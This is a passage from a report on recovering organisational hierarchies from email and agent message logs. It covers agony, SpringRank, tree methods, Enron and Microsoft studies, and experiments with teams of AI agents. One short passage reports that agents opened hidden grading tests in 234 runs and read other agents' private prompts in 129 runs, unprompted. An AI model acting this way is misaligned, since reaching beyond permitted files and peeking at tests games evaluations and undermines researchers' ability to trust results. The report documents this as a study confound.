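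This connection holds in general, because minimising agony is equivalent to finding the largest set of messages in which every party sends exactly as many as it receives. *Faster way to agony* (2019) uses this equivalence and presents a quicker algorithm for the problem.

Dividing by the number of messages gives a hierarchy score from 0 to 1:

h = 1 − (minimum agony / number of messages) = 1 − 50/66 = 0.24.

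So removing the loops leaves 16 of the 66 emails (24%), all of which go upwards. The score would be 0 if traffic between every pair were balanced, and agony would then find no levels. It would be 1 if the messages contained no loops. But *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* notes that agony treats any network without loops as a perfect hierarchy, whether or not it looks like a chain of command. Five agents who each pass their work to the next and never hear back would score 1, even if none of them could tell another what to do.

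Agony is practical partly because its penalty grows steadily, which makes an efficient exact solution possible. A flat penalty of 1 for every message that breaks the ranking would be simpler, but minimising it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. The early algorithms counted each arrow once, so they couldn't directly use the number of messages. Tatti extended the method to weighted arrows and let users set a maximum number of levels. That would help an investigator who already knows that a system has, say, only an orchestrator level and a subagent level.

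More than one ranking may have the lowest penalty. If C and D both write to E and to nobody else, C and D can share a level or sit on different ones, as long as both are below E. Tatti computes a standard solution that ranks everyone as high as possible without raising the penalty and uses the fewest levels. This makes results repeatable, but an investigator shouldn't read too much into a position that differs in other rankings with the same penalty.

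A more serious problem is that the ranking with the lowest agony may be wrong. *Resolution of ranking hierarchies in directed networks* (2016) examined networks generated from a known ranking and found that a different ranking can have lower agony than the true one. In such cases, even computing the minimum exactly gives the wrong ranking.

### SpringRank

SpringRank gives each party a position on a continuous scale instead of a whole-number level. *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (De Bacco, Larremore and Moore, 2017) describes each interaction as a spring between two parties, at rest when the party that seems senior is exactly one unit above the other. Interactions pull in conflicting directions, so the method looks for the positions that leave the least total energy in the springs.

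For the office, let Aᵢⱼ be the number of emails that j sent to i, so that each email is a vote that its recipient ranks higher. If sᵢ is the rank of party i, the total energy is

E(s) = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation per party:

Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼᵢ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = received(i) − sent(i).

The right-hand side is just net flow. The left-hand side multiplies each difference in rank by the total traffic between the two people, and this is what lets SpringRank correct net flow's mistake. Only differences in rank matter, so one party's rank can be fixed at any value. With M at 0, the equations for the other three are:

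- H: 16 × s(H) = 4
- A: 32 × s(A) − 10 × s(B) = −6
- B: 28 × s(B) − 10 × s(A) = −6

The first equation gives s(H) = 4/16 = 0.25. Solving the other two together gives s(A) = −228/796 = −0.29 and s(B) = −252/796 = −0.32. The order is H, M, A, B, which is correct except that A and B have equal rank.

H's rank equals the flow asymmetry of that pair, (10 − 6)/16. In any network without a closed ring of contacts, SpringRank sets the gap between each pair's ranks to the pair's asymmetry. A, B and M form a ring, and their three gaps can't all match the asymmetries. Based only on their emails with M, A would be at −0.27 and B at −0.33, but the ten evenly split emails between A and B pull their ranks closer together.

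But the correct answer rests on little evidence. If a fair coin had decided the direction of each of the 16 emails between H and M, a split of 10 to 6 or wider would occur about 45% of the time. De Bacco and colleagues provide a formula for this uncertainty that depends on a parameter β, which is higher when messages follow the ranking more reliably. With β at about 1, the value that fits the office best, the gap of 0.25 between H and M has a standard deviation of 0.25. The gap of 0.03 between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.22, so it is too small to show which of them ranks higher.

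The same parameter turns ranks into predictions. Given that an email passes between i and j, the probability that i received it is

P(i received) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

An investigator can hide a fifth of the messages, compute ranks from the rest, and test how well those ranks predict the direction of the hidden messages. De Bacco and colleagues used this kind of test to compare ranking methods on data with no known true ranking. The test can show that traffic follows a consistent order, but not that the order reflects authority.

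SpringRank also makes an assumption about who communicates at all. In the full model, the expected number of emails from j to i is

c × exp(−(β/2)(sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²),

where c sets the overall amount of traffic. People mostly write to someone about one step above them, and rarely to someone far above or far below. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) objects that β is doing two separate jobs here. It controls how consistently interactions follow rank and also how strongly people prefer contacts of similar rank. A team of agents could follow rank strictly when reporting upwards and still report to the head as often as to their own manager. A single β can't describe that team well.

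Small logs cause another problem, because one unanswered message can decide who ranks first. In the eight-message log about the missing file, the orchestrator sent B two messages and got one back, while the reviewer sent B one message and got none. If we count each message as a vote for the sender this time, SpringRank puts the orchestrator 0.33 above B and the reviewer 1.00 above B, which places the reviewer at the top of the whole team.

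De Bacco and colleagues offer an optional correction that adds a spring of strength α pulling every party's score towards zero. It affects parties with little traffic the most. Setting α = 2 makes SpringRank equivalent to an existing method for ranking sports teams, and reduces the reviewer's lead over the orchestrator from 0.67 to 0.22, but the reviewer still ranks first.

### Finding each person's direct superior

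Turning a ranking into an organisation chart requires a rule for choosing each person's superior from the people ranked above them. For Enron, Duczynski and Yin (2015), in *Hierarchy detection through email network analysis*, suggest that if two people have similarly high scores, the one with the stronger connection to an employee is that employee's superior.

A simple version for the office takes the SpringRank order and links each person to the higher-ranked person with whom they exchanged the most emails. Only H ranks above M, so M reports to H. A exchanged 22 emails with M and none with H, and B exchanged 18 with M, 10 with A and none with H, so both report to M. The resulting chart is correct, including B's link, even though SpringRank wrongly put A slightly above B. But an error near the top of a ranking carries over into the chart. If the ranking came from net flow, M would be at the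 top and H would report to M.

#### The maximum spanning tree

A maximum spanning tree finds the links in a chain of command without ranking anyone. The method counts the messages sent in both directions between each pair, then picks the set of links with the highest total that connects everyone without loops. This assumes that most contact is between people and their direct superiors or subordinates.

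A standard way to build it is to go through the pairs from busiest to quietest and add each link unless it would close a loop:

1. M and A, 22 emails: add.
2. M and B, 18 emails: add.
3. H and M, 16 emails: add.
4. A and B, 10 emails: leave out, because M already connects them.

The resulting tree has the three correct links and a total of 56, but the links have no direction. M is in the middle, and the tree fits an office run by H, M, or even A. An investigator who already knows who is at the top can orient every link by working outwards from that person.

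Frequent messages between colleagues can also distort the tree. If A and B had exchanged 20 emails instead of 10, their link would have been stronger than the one between M and B. With H at the top, B would then appear to report to A. Two agents that edit the same program might easily talk to each other more than to the agent that assigned their work.

Duczynski and Yin describe several measures of link strength from earlier Enron research, which can help or hurt here. One takes the geometric mean of the two directions, √(Wᵢⱼ × Wⱼᵢ), which is zero if only one party writes. That would remove the reviewer from the missing-file network. Another gives less weight to emails with long copy lists. Each email that lists two people among c copied recipients adds 1/√(1 + c) to their link, so a message copied to 15 people adds a quarter of a point. This seems sensible for broadcasts among agents, though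 it would also reduce the weight of an important order sent to everyone.

Removing weak links before building a tree can remove the most senior people. When Duczynski and Yin raised the minimum strength for a link in the Enron network, the people highest in the hierarchy dropped out first, because their mail overlapped little with anyone else's. A spanning tree built from the full network has to include these people.

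#### Keeping the direction

A maximum arborescence is the directed version of this tree. It gives everyone except the one person at the top exactly one superior, and maximises the total number of messages that people send to their superiors. The method assumes that people write to their own superior more than to anyone else.

The best tree with H at the top scores 36, because M sends H 10 emails, A sends M 14 and B sends M 12. The best tree with M at the top scores 32, because H sends M only 6. The best trees with A or B at the top score 26 each. The method finds the whole chart, including its direction. It would also do so with the busier exchange between A and B, in which each sends the other 10 emails, because B would still send more to M. But H again ranks above M only because M sends H 10 emails and H sends M 6.

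#### Scoring whole trees by distance

*Inferring the Maximum Likelihood Hierarchy in Social Networks* (Maiya and Berger-Wolf, 2009) looks for the hierarchy that makes the observed traffic most probable. Under a distance-based likelihood, people interact less the further apart they are in the hierarchy. Distance is the number of links between two people on the chart. M is one link from A, and A is two links from B because the path between them runs through M.

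In a simple version, each email independently falls to a pair of people, and the chance for a pair halves with every extra step between them. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j in a proposed tree T, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of emails they exchanged in both directions, then

pᵢⱼ = 2^(−dᵢⱼ) / (sum of 2^(−d) over all pairs)

L(T) = product over all pairs of pᵢⱼ^Nᵢⱼ.

In the true tree, 56 of the office's 66 emails are between people one step apart and 10 are between people two steps apart. The best competitor, a chain running from H to M to A to B, puts 48 emails one step apart and 18 two steps apart. The true tree comes out about six times as likely as the chain. This method has an advantage over a spanning tree because it uses all the traffic, including the pairs that never write to each other, while a spanning tree ignores everything outside the links it selects.

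However, this simple version can't identify who is at the top either. Moving the top of the chart from H to M doesn't change any distance, so the likelihood stays the same. To choose between H and M, a model would also need to use the direction of messages or some difference in how superiors and subordinates behave.

Searching for the best tree is also harder. Four people can form 64 different trees, counting the choice of who is at the top, and ten people can form a billion. A program can check every tree for a small office, but for larger groups it usually has to improve one tree step by step and may miss the best one.

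All these methods give each party at most one direct superior, which may be wrong even for people. In the part of Enron's chart that Duczynski and Yin reconstructed, 4 of 58 people had two direct superiors. An agent could easily have more than one, for instance if a developer lets both an orchestrator and a reviewer give a subagent instructions. A tree would have to omit one of those relationships and could not show that it was missing.

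### The methods side by side

The directions below follow the office example, in which messages tend to go from subordinates to superiors. Where superiors send more messages than they receive, the assumptions about direction need reversing.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net flow | Superiors receive more than they send | Messages sent and received by each party | A score for each party |
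| Reciprocation | Superiors get answers more often than they give them | Counts in both directions for each pair, ideally with replies linked to requests | Two percentages for each party |
| Title classifier | People with similar traffic hold similar positions | Message counts, plus known titles for some people | A broad title for each person |
| Columbia score and CorpRank | Important people are busier and better connected, and get faster replies | Message counts and times | A score for each person, which can be cut into levels |
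| Agony | Messages go up, and those that go further down are stronger evidence against a ranking | Counts in both directions for each pair | Whole-number levels and a hierarchy score |
| SpringRank | Messages mostly go to someone about one step up | Counts in both directions for each pair | A rank on a continuous scale |
| Maximum spanning tree | People have most contact with direct superiors and subordinates | Total messages for each pair | Links without direction |
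| Maximum arborescence | People write most to their direct superior | Counts in both directions for each pair | A full chart with one party at the top |
| Distance-based likelihood | Contact falls as distance in the hierarchy grows | Total messages for each pair, and a rule for how fast contact falls | The most probable tree, without a top in the simplest version |

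## How accurately these methods recover real company hierarchies

To test these methods, researchers need a company's emails and a reliable record of who reported to whom. Companies rarely release either, so many of the tests use the Enron emails. Working out which of two people is more senior is fairly easy, but naming a particular employee's manager is much harder. The best method in one Enron study named the right manager only about half the time.

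### What the Enron emails contain

The regulator that investigated Enron released 158 mailboxes, which *Vertical Information Transmission in Organizations* (Bregolin, 2024) attributes to 149 employees. *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues, 2012) points out that law enforcement chose these people because their email was likely to matter in court, so they tended to be senior. The version of the data used in *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (Nurek and Michalski, 2019) lists 40 chief executives, presidents and vice presidents but only 37 directors and managers, who far outnumber those top executives in most companies.

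The collection also misses most of the company's email. An email is usually absent if neither its sender nor any recipient owned one of the released mailboxes. Agarwal and colleagues found emails between 21% of possible pairs of mailbox owners, but between only 0.008% of possible pairs of other people. Rowe and colleagues also cite evidence that some emails were deleted, or were lost when researchers converted the files.

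Enron was also an unusual company. Its chief executive, Jeff Skilling, resigned in August 2001 after six months in the job, and the firm went bankrupt that December, so emails from those months may reflect the crisis more than the normal chain of command. Nurek and Michalski assumed that the company's structure stayed the same for more than three years, which seems unlikely.

No official source has confirmed Enron's full hierarchy, so researchers have had to piece it together. Namata and colleagues took job titles from trial documents and earlier versions of the data. Agarwal and colleagues searched email attachments for organisation charts and copied them out by hand, which gave them 1,518 employees and 2,155 links between a manager and a direct subordinate. A single tree of 1,518 people would have only 1,517 links, so some employees must have more than one manager in the data, either because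 they really did or because charts from different dates disagree.

### Telling who is more senior

Namata and colleagues used classifiers to sort 124 people into six job titles. Using only the total number of emails each person sent and received, the classifiers got 53.2% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Adding counts of emails to and from people with each title raised the figure to over 62%, but an investigator would need to know those titles already. Most wrong answers were close to the correct title. For example, the classifiers mainly confused directors with vice presidents, one step up, or managers, one step down.

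Rowe and colleagues tried their score on a 54-person electricity trading unit. It ranked the unit's head first, but ranked two administrative assistants second and third, and two vice presidents 17th and 24th, behind several specialists. They suggest that such mismatches give an insight into the unit's true social hierarchy, as opposed to its official one. That may be partly right, since an assistant who controls the head's diary can have a lot of influence. But the official hierarchy can't test the method if mismatches are treated as insights rather than errors.

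Rowe and colleagues also didn't compare their score with a simpler one. In their data, the head handled 1,266 emails and the next busiest person 739, so counting emails would have picked out the same person.

Creamer and colleagues compared results from CorpRank, the successor to this score, with Enron's organisation chart, pay lists and court proceedings. Pay and court records are reasonable evidence of who was important, but they don't show who could give orders to whom.

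Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger test of the simple rule that the person with more email contacts is the more senior. They applied it to 13,724 pairs in which one person was above the other in the chart, either directly or by several levels. The rule was right for 83.9% of the pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Although it doesn't use the direction of emails, it also beat a classifier based on wording among pairs who had written to each other.

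The result varied with whose mailboxes the regulator had released:

| Who owned a released mailbox | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both people | 440 | 79.3% |
| Only one | 6,436 | 93.8% |
| Neither | 6,847 | 74.6% |

The high figure in the middle row is probably misleading. The data include nearly all of a mailbox owner's contacts but only some of anyone else's, and the owners tended to be senior. A rule that always picked the mailbox owner might therefore do about as well without counting any contacts. The other two rows, at 75% to 79%, are a better guide to how well the rule would work elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues tested only pairs with a known chain of command between them, and did not try to predict whether one person had authority over another.

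Other measures gave mixed results at Enron. In a project for an undergraduate research seminar, Hardin, Sarkis and P. C. URC (2014) tried six measures of how central each person was in the network, and only two of Enron's main executives reached the top ten. Nickel and Kiela, in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry* (2018), placed employees on a map in curved space, using the total number of emails between each pair. A person's distance from the centre of the map tracked rank at least as well as common measures of centrality.

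Two studies of healthier companies are more encouraging. *Measuring the Impact Factor of Agents within an Organization Using Communication Patterns*, by Palacios-Huerta and Prat, analyzed emails among the top executives of a large retailer. It ranked the executives with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which here gives a high score to people who receive messages from others with high scores. The resulting order matched their formal ranking exactly, though ordering a group of top executives is a much smaller task than drawing a whole company's chart.

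*Email as Spectroscopy*, by Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman, mapped HP Labs, a research organisation of about 400 people, using emails sent in late 2002 and early 2003. The map tended to place people who emailed each other often close together. The 23 people nearest the centre were on average 2.05 levels below the lab's director. The average for each of the four rings around them was between 3.4 and 4.0 levels, and people in the outermost ring were slightly more senior on average than those in the two rings inside it. The map was therefore useful for identifying the leadership but much less useful for ranking everyone else.

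The same emails were good at revealing who worked together. An algorithm divided the staff into 66 communities, 49 of which lay entirely within one official unit. Tyler and colleagues interviewed 16 people from seven of the communities, and all 16 agreed that their community reflected reality. Each of the seven included a manager or coordinator, but the interviewees had to identify that person.

### Naming the direct manager

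Jaber, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring Offline Hierarchical Ties from Online Social Networks*, took on the harder problem of identifying a particular person's manager. Their data covered 155 Enron employees and included 147 known links between a manager and a direct subordinate. Picking one of an employee's 154 colleagues at random would find the manager less than 1% of the time.

The first method was rooted PageRank, a version of PageRank that measures how important others are to one person. It starts from an employee, follows email links at random and keeps returning to the same employee. The colleague it reached most often was the employee's manager in 32% of cases.

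The second method used timing. For each week t, Jaber and colleagues took the number of emails between employee x and colleague y, nₜ, and divided it by the number between x and everyone, Nₜ. They then added up the weekly shares:

score(x, y) = Σₜ nₜ / Nₜ.

This favours steady contact over short bursts. Suppose an employee exchanges 50 emails in one week, 40 of them with a colleague and 5 with the manager. In each of the next three weeks, the employee exchanges 4 emails, 2 of them with the manager and none with that colleague. The colleague has the higher email total, 40 to 11, but the manager has the higher score, 1.6 to 0.8.

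Ranking an employee's colleagues by timing put the manager first in 39% of cases. The best result, 48%, came from keeping the three or four colleagues with the highest timing scores and reordering them by rooted PageRank. However, Jaber et al. chose that cut-off after trying every value from 2 to 20 on the same employees, so the method would probably do worse at a new company.

Shortlists of likely managers were much more reliable than single guesses. Rooted PageRank alone ranked the manager among the top eight colleagues about 90% of the time.

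### The Microsoft test

Josephs et al. (2022), in *Communication Network Dynamics in a Large Organizational Hierarchy*, ran the strongest test of these methods. They studied Microsoft email from May 2019, covering 241,718 employees in 88 "teams", which averaged about 2,700 people and were more like divisions. They had the company's true reporting tree, so they didn't need to guess who managed whom.

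The email data supported two assumptions behind the ranking methods. Employees close together in the tree exchanged more email than those far apart, as spanning trees and the distance-based likelihood assume. Senior people's emails were also more likely to be part of a two-way exchange, which supports using reciprocation.

#### Do emails go up more than down?

Josephs et al. tested whether email traffic up and down the hierarchy was symmetric. They used permutation tests, which reshuffle the data many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. Traffic was symmetric when they measured distance as the difference in level between sender and recipient, but asymmetric when they used signed path length, which counts the steps along reporting lines and gives upward and downward emails opposite signs.

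These results can both be true because the first measure mixes people who are close in the tree with people who are far apart. An employee's own manager is one level up and one step away. The manager of a neighbouring group is also one level up, but three steps away, because the path runs through both managers' boss. Here is an invented example:

| Manager and employee | Difference in level | Steps apart | Emails up | Emails down |
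|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Neighbouring groups | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | | | 70 | 70 |

Josephs et al. can find balanced email traffic between levels and still conclude that more information flows up the reporting lines than down. Grouped by level, 70 emails go each way. Grouped by path length, the emails show that employees write to their own managers more than they hear back, while the opposite holds between neighbouring groups.

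This is of limited help to an investigator because both measures require the true tree, which the investigator is trying to find. Even if more messages go up the hierarchy than down across thousands of pairs, the more frequent sender in any one pair may not be the subordinate.

#### Which method rebuilt the tree best?

Josephs et al. found only three earlier methods that try to recover a tree-like structure from employees' messages. Neither agony nor Maiya and Berger-Wolf's distance-based method consistently beat the baseline. The maximum spanning tree, which links the pairs with the most contact, did best.

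Agony may have performed poorly because it relies on an imbalance in traffic between levels, and traffic between Microsoft's levels was balanced overall. The distance-based method makes the same main assumption as the spanning tree, but its search may have ended on poor trees.

The winning method counted the total number of emails between each pair and apparently ignored who sent them, so its tree did not show who was at the top. Its success fits the Enron results, where total counts did about as well as separate counts of emails sent and received. There is only weak evidence that flow asymmetry, the most intuitive sign of rank, helps to rebuild a company's chart.

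Josephs et al. plot each method's score but don't report what share of employees it matched with the right manager, so we can't tell how good the best method was. We also can't tell whether the spanning tree would beat the 48% that Jaber and colleagues achieved at Enron.

### What people send up and down

A method based on message counts treats a progress report and an order alike. To separate them in Enron's emails, Bregolin had GPT-3.5 put each email into one category, such as providing information, requesting information, or delegating a task or asking for a service. Removing emails that were unrelated to work or had no useful content left 82,173 emails from 1,130 employees.

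About 67% of emails to a boss's boss provided information, compared with about 42% of emails to a subordinate's subordinate. Emails to subordinates were more likely to request information. Delegation was less common overall and more likely to go down the hierarchy than up. So even between managers and their staff, most emails are not orders, and a count of all emails mainly measures the exchange of information.

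These figures are approximate. The delegation category also includes requests for a service, so an employee who asks a manager to sign a form could appear to be delegating upwards. Mailbox owners sent 69% of the emails, so the results largely reflect the habits of 132 people. Bregolin also left out administrative assistants, because their place on the chart isn't comparable with other staff's. This is reasonable, and it would have removed the assistants who came second and third in the trading unit, but an investigator can only do it if they know the job titles.

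Just after Jeffrey Skilling resigned as CEO during Enron's crisis, managers' emails to subordinates became more likely to provide information and less likely to request it. An investigator who had learned from calmer months that information mostly goes from subordinates to managers could have mistaken some managers for subordinates.

### Employees with two managers

Some organisations use matrix management, which gives people two direct superiors, so a single tree cannot represent the hierarchy. In a full matrix, an employee belongs to a group of people with similar skills under a line manager, while a separate project manager directs the employee's daily work. Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014), in *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, studied Los Alamos National Laboratory, which partly follows this model.

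A tree method that keeps only each employee's busiest link would probably keep the link to the project manager, because line managers in a full matrix organization have little to do with daily work. The chart would then omit the line manager, who also has authority over the employee.

Sims and colleagues added up the email traffic between different types of unit at Los Alamos. On the technical side, most of it ran from administration to management, then to programmes, then to working groups, and back again, so the emails did not reveal two separate chains of command. The researchers concluded that the technical programmes had become go-betweens for managers and groups. But they mapped 456 units, not individual reporting lines, so it remains an open question whether email could reveal both of a particular employee's managers.

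Support staff also make managers harder to identify. In one small research group, the two most central people were managers and the third was a technical support worker. In a larger group, administrative assistants, seminar organisers and project leaders were about as central as the managers. Support staff also send announcements on a manager's behalf, so the sender in the log is not the person with the authority. Sims and colleagues used a rough model to estimate that about six people help each manager in this way, but the estimate depends on how many people they assumed report to each manager.

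Producing a shortlist of likely managers for a given employee is more realistic than producing a complete organization chart. The shortlist can include both managers if the employee has two, and an investigator can check it by asking a few people. In a chart, errors also compound along each reporting chain. If each link has a 48% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three links will be entirely right only 11% of the time. A rough order of seniority is easier to recover, because a method can place most people near their true level even when it gets their managers wrong.

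## What experiments show about leaders and message traffic in AI teams

Researchers who set up a team of AI agents know who was in charge because they wrote the instructions, whereas researchers studying Enron had to piece together an organisation chart. AI teams are therefore good for testing the ranking methods' assumption that leaders communicate differently from everyone else. None of the experiments below applied agony or SpringRank to its logs, but they show what kind of traffic those methods would have to work with. So far, traffic has been quite a good guide to a team's layout but a poor guide to who leads it.

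### What timing reveals

A team's wiring is the set of links along which its agents pass text to each other. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that wiring clearly affects the timing of calls to the language model. They wired teams of four agents in three ways and ran each version 500 times. In the sequence, the agents took turns in a fixed order. In the star, one agent (the solver) proposed an answer, and the others then reviewed it simultaneously. In the full mesh, each of the four agents wrote to the other three at once, producing 12 messages per round.

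| | Sequence | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between calls shorter than 50 milliseconds | 0% | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| Median gap | 4.49 s | 0.0004 s | 0.236 s |
| Average gap | 4.83 s | 4.87 s | 1.09 s |
| Most calls running at once | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Calls per run | 14 | 16 | 30 |

The very short gaps appear when the software starts several calls together. In the sequence, each agent had to wait for the previous one to finish, which usually took several seconds. An investigator who finds two calls running at once can therefore rule out a strict sequence. The average gap would not distinguish the sequence from the star, because the star's long waits for reviewers offset its very short gaps.

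But the timing doesn't show who had authority. The same orchestrator ran the discussion in all three versions by sending out the calls, yet the timing changed completely. The agent at the centre of the star was the solver, whose work the others checked. The bursts would look the same whether the solver was a manager consulting three advisers or a junior whose draft needed three approvals.

The exact figures will also vary between systems. Lamagna and colleagues used one small model (Llama-3.2-3B), one family of tasks and one computer. They pooled thousands of gaps from each version, and a single run with 14 calls would give an investigator much less data.

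Message text can also reveal which agents are linked. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion* that the best attempts to infer hidden links from transcripts scored over 0.87 out of 1, and 0.62 when the system disguised them. A link here means only that one agent can receive another's messages, so an investigator could identify every link and still not know whether the messages were orders, reports or requests for help.

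### A coordinator in name only

Destefanis and Aste tested whether appointing a leader changes a team's message traffic. Their 1,902 runs all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and any agent could message any other. Each team wrote a program, which the researchers graded with a fixed set of tests.

The teams worked on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the researchers split one program's specification into four parts, such as the discount rules and the output order. They gave these parts to different agents, who had to reassemble the specification. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing program and had to agree with its neighbours on what to pass along.

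The main experiments used teams of one, two, four or eight agents. Some teams were flat, with no leader. In the others, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, and no other agent's prompt mentioned this. The researchers also varied whether agents could coordinate through shared files. In some runs, they gave two agents contradictory rules, for example on whether an order for zero items was valid, so that somebody would have to settle the conflict.

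#### No hub formed

If the title of coordinator had worked, messages should have concentrated on the agent that held it. Destefanis and Aste therefore looked for channels that carried a disproportionate share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and 2 among 1,077 on the chained task. Teams of four showed the same pattern, with or without a coordinator.

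They used a test called a disparity filter, which measures how surprising a channel's share would be if an agent divided its traffic at random. In the standard version, if an agent has k contacts and one of them accounts for a share p of its traffic, the probability of a share at least that large is

(1 − p)^(k − 1).

A channel stands out if this probability is below 0.05. If an agent is in touch with all seven colleagues, its channel to one of them stands out only when it carries more than about 39% of the agent's traffic, compared with an even share of 14%.

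This test is strict and can miss a hub altogether. Suppose the network were a perfect star, in which a coordinator exchanged ten messages with each of seven subagents and the subagents never wrote to each other. The coordinator's traffic would be evenly spread and each subagent would have only one contact, so no channel would stand out and the filter would find nothing.

The coordinator teams probably weren't stars, though. In flat teams of eight on the distributed task, the average agent kept up contact with 5.5 of its seven colleagues, compared with the 1.75 it would average in a star. Adding a line to one agent's prompt seems unlikely to have removed most of those links. The coordinator's share of all messages sent and received would be a more direct measure, and anyone could compute it from the data that Destefanis and Aste released.

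#### Who sent the most messages

In teams of eight on the distributed task, the specification had too few parts for every agent, so four agents had none. These four sent 62% of all messages, averaging 13.7 each per run against 8.4 for the agents that held a part, because they had to ask the others for everything.

A ranking by messages sent would therefore put the agents who knew least at the top. Ranking them by messages received would also mislead, because it would favor agents who held information that others needed. The researchers had distributed that information themselves, so holding it was not a sign of authority, though it sometimes is in a company.

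The lack of a hub may also be partly because all the agents ran on one model. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) examined teams that mixed stronger and weaker models and formed their own networks. The stronger or larger models consistently took more central positions, as did agents with certain prompts. Hubs can therefore form among AI agents, but a hub in a mixed team may be the most capable agent rather than the one in charge.

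Message logs from larger teams contained even less evidence of who directed whom. The teams of sixteen relied mostly on broadcasts, and in 12 of the 20 runs where agents could choose whether to use files, no agent sent a message to a named recipient. If each broadcast counted as a message to every other agent, net flow would just rank agents by how often they broadcast.

#### Did the coordinator help?

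The coordinator made no reliable difference to success either. When the researchers banned shared files on the distributed task with contradictory rules, flat teams of eight at first seemed to do better, succeeding in all 20 runs, while teams with a coordinator succeeded in 6 of 10.

However, agents opened the hidden tests in 234 of the original runs, although no prompt suggested it. Destefanis and Aste repeated the key comparisons in 244 further runs, with dummy files in place of the tests, and the difference disappeared. In these runs, teams facing contradictory rules succeeded about three quarters of the time, with or without a coordinator.

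In 129 of the original runs, an agent opened another agent's private prompt. Some agents may therefore have learned who the coordinator was from a file rather than a message.

Agents can discuss a decision at length even when none of them has the authority to make it. On an eight-step chained task, leaderless teams of eight failed all ten runs because two agents handled rounding differently. One passed on unrounded figures, as its instructions required, and the other was supposed to round everything at the end. Each knew only its own half of the rule. All ten teams discussed rounding without settling it. In teams of two and four, one agent was responsible for both steps, and nine runs in ten succeeded. An investigator who saw only the message traffic might take a long exchange between two agents as a sign that one was supervising the other.

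#### A title without powers

The main objection to this experiment is that the coordinator had a title but no authority. The other agents' prompts gave them no reason to defer to it, and it couldn't reject their work or control who wrote to whom.

Destefanis and Aste acknowledge that they tested leadership in name only, and they suggest next testing a team whose messages must go through a central agent. Their results are good evidence that a title in one agent's prompt doesn't create a hub. They provide little evidence about an orchestrator that starts its own subagents, assigns their tasks and receives their results, because the software would route much of the traffic through that orchestrator.

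A team may not treat an agent as its coordinator even when a prompt gives it that title, so an investigator who finds a flat pattern of messages can't conclude that no agent held the title.

### A manager who can send work back

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) compared a manager who had a real power with one who lacked it. The teams wrote business reports on gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, who all read from and added to a shared record.

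Two teams reported on each of 43 laptops, making 86 runs. In the flat team, the Manager passed the work along and could comment, but its prompt said it had no authority to reject anything. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could order a worker to revise, up to twice per run. When it did, the software added the order to that worker's input and ran the worker again. For each laptop, the researchers assigned models to the five roles at random and used the same assignment in both teams.

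The two forms differed mainly in a single authority link, which Agachan and colleagues describe as the only difference. But the hierarchical Manager also read the whole shared record after each step, while the flat Manager read only the latest piece of work. The hierarchical Manager could also decide when to end the run. These additional differences could explain some of the difference in results.

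#### What the power did to the reports

The power to reject work made the reports slightly worse. A panel of five language models gave the flat teams an average of 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness and the hierarchical teams 4.62. Flat teams also scored about 0.09 points higher for clarity, though that result depended on which models were on the panel. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed, and overall they chose the flat team's report only slightly more often than the hierarchical team's. Both kinds of team stated the laptops' specifications almost perfectly.

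The change in wording is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Reports from hierarchical teams were about as long as the others but had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per thousand words. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens.

The hedging appeared during revision. The hierarchical Writer's first draft, written before any order to revise, had about as many hedges as the flat team's report. In the 31 runs with a second draft, the Writer added almost two hedges per thousand words. It typically kept 88% of the earlier text and never substantially rewrote a report.

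The Manager's authority measurably influenced the text only when the Manager used it. In 11 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the Manager never used that authority, and those reports scored no worse than the flat teams' reports on the same laptops.

#### Would the logs show the difference?

Agachan and colleagues also list the order in which the workers took their turns. The table leaves out the Researcher and the Manager.

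| Order of turns | Flat runs | Hierarchical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, Writer, Critic | 43 | 8 |
| Writer, Critic | 0 | 3 |
| At least one more turn after the Critic's first | 0 | 32 |

An investigator who saw only the order of turns could identify 32 of the 43 hierarchical runs by the extra turns after the Critic's. Three others lacked an Analyst turn, which isn't evidence about the Manager's power. The remaining eight had the same order as every flat run, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the Manager had been able to reject the work.

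Even the 32 runs with extra turns could mislead an observer about who was in charge. In 31 of them, the Writer took a turn straight after the Critic, so someone who saw only the workers' turns might conclude that the Critic had sent the report back, when the Manager had made that decision. The execution graph would show that the Manager triggered the Writer's turn. But the Manager also chose the next worker in the flat teams, so the graph wouldn't show that it could reject the Writer's work.

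Message counts would probably be even less useful. Each order to revise adds one message from the Manager to the Writer, and the new draft adds one in return, so the difference between the two directions stays the same however often the Manager exercises its authority. Timing, sequence and content are all more promising here than that difference. The clearest evidence in the log would be the text of the order, which specifies what the Writer must fix. If the Manager gave no order, an investigator would need its prompt or the program's settings.

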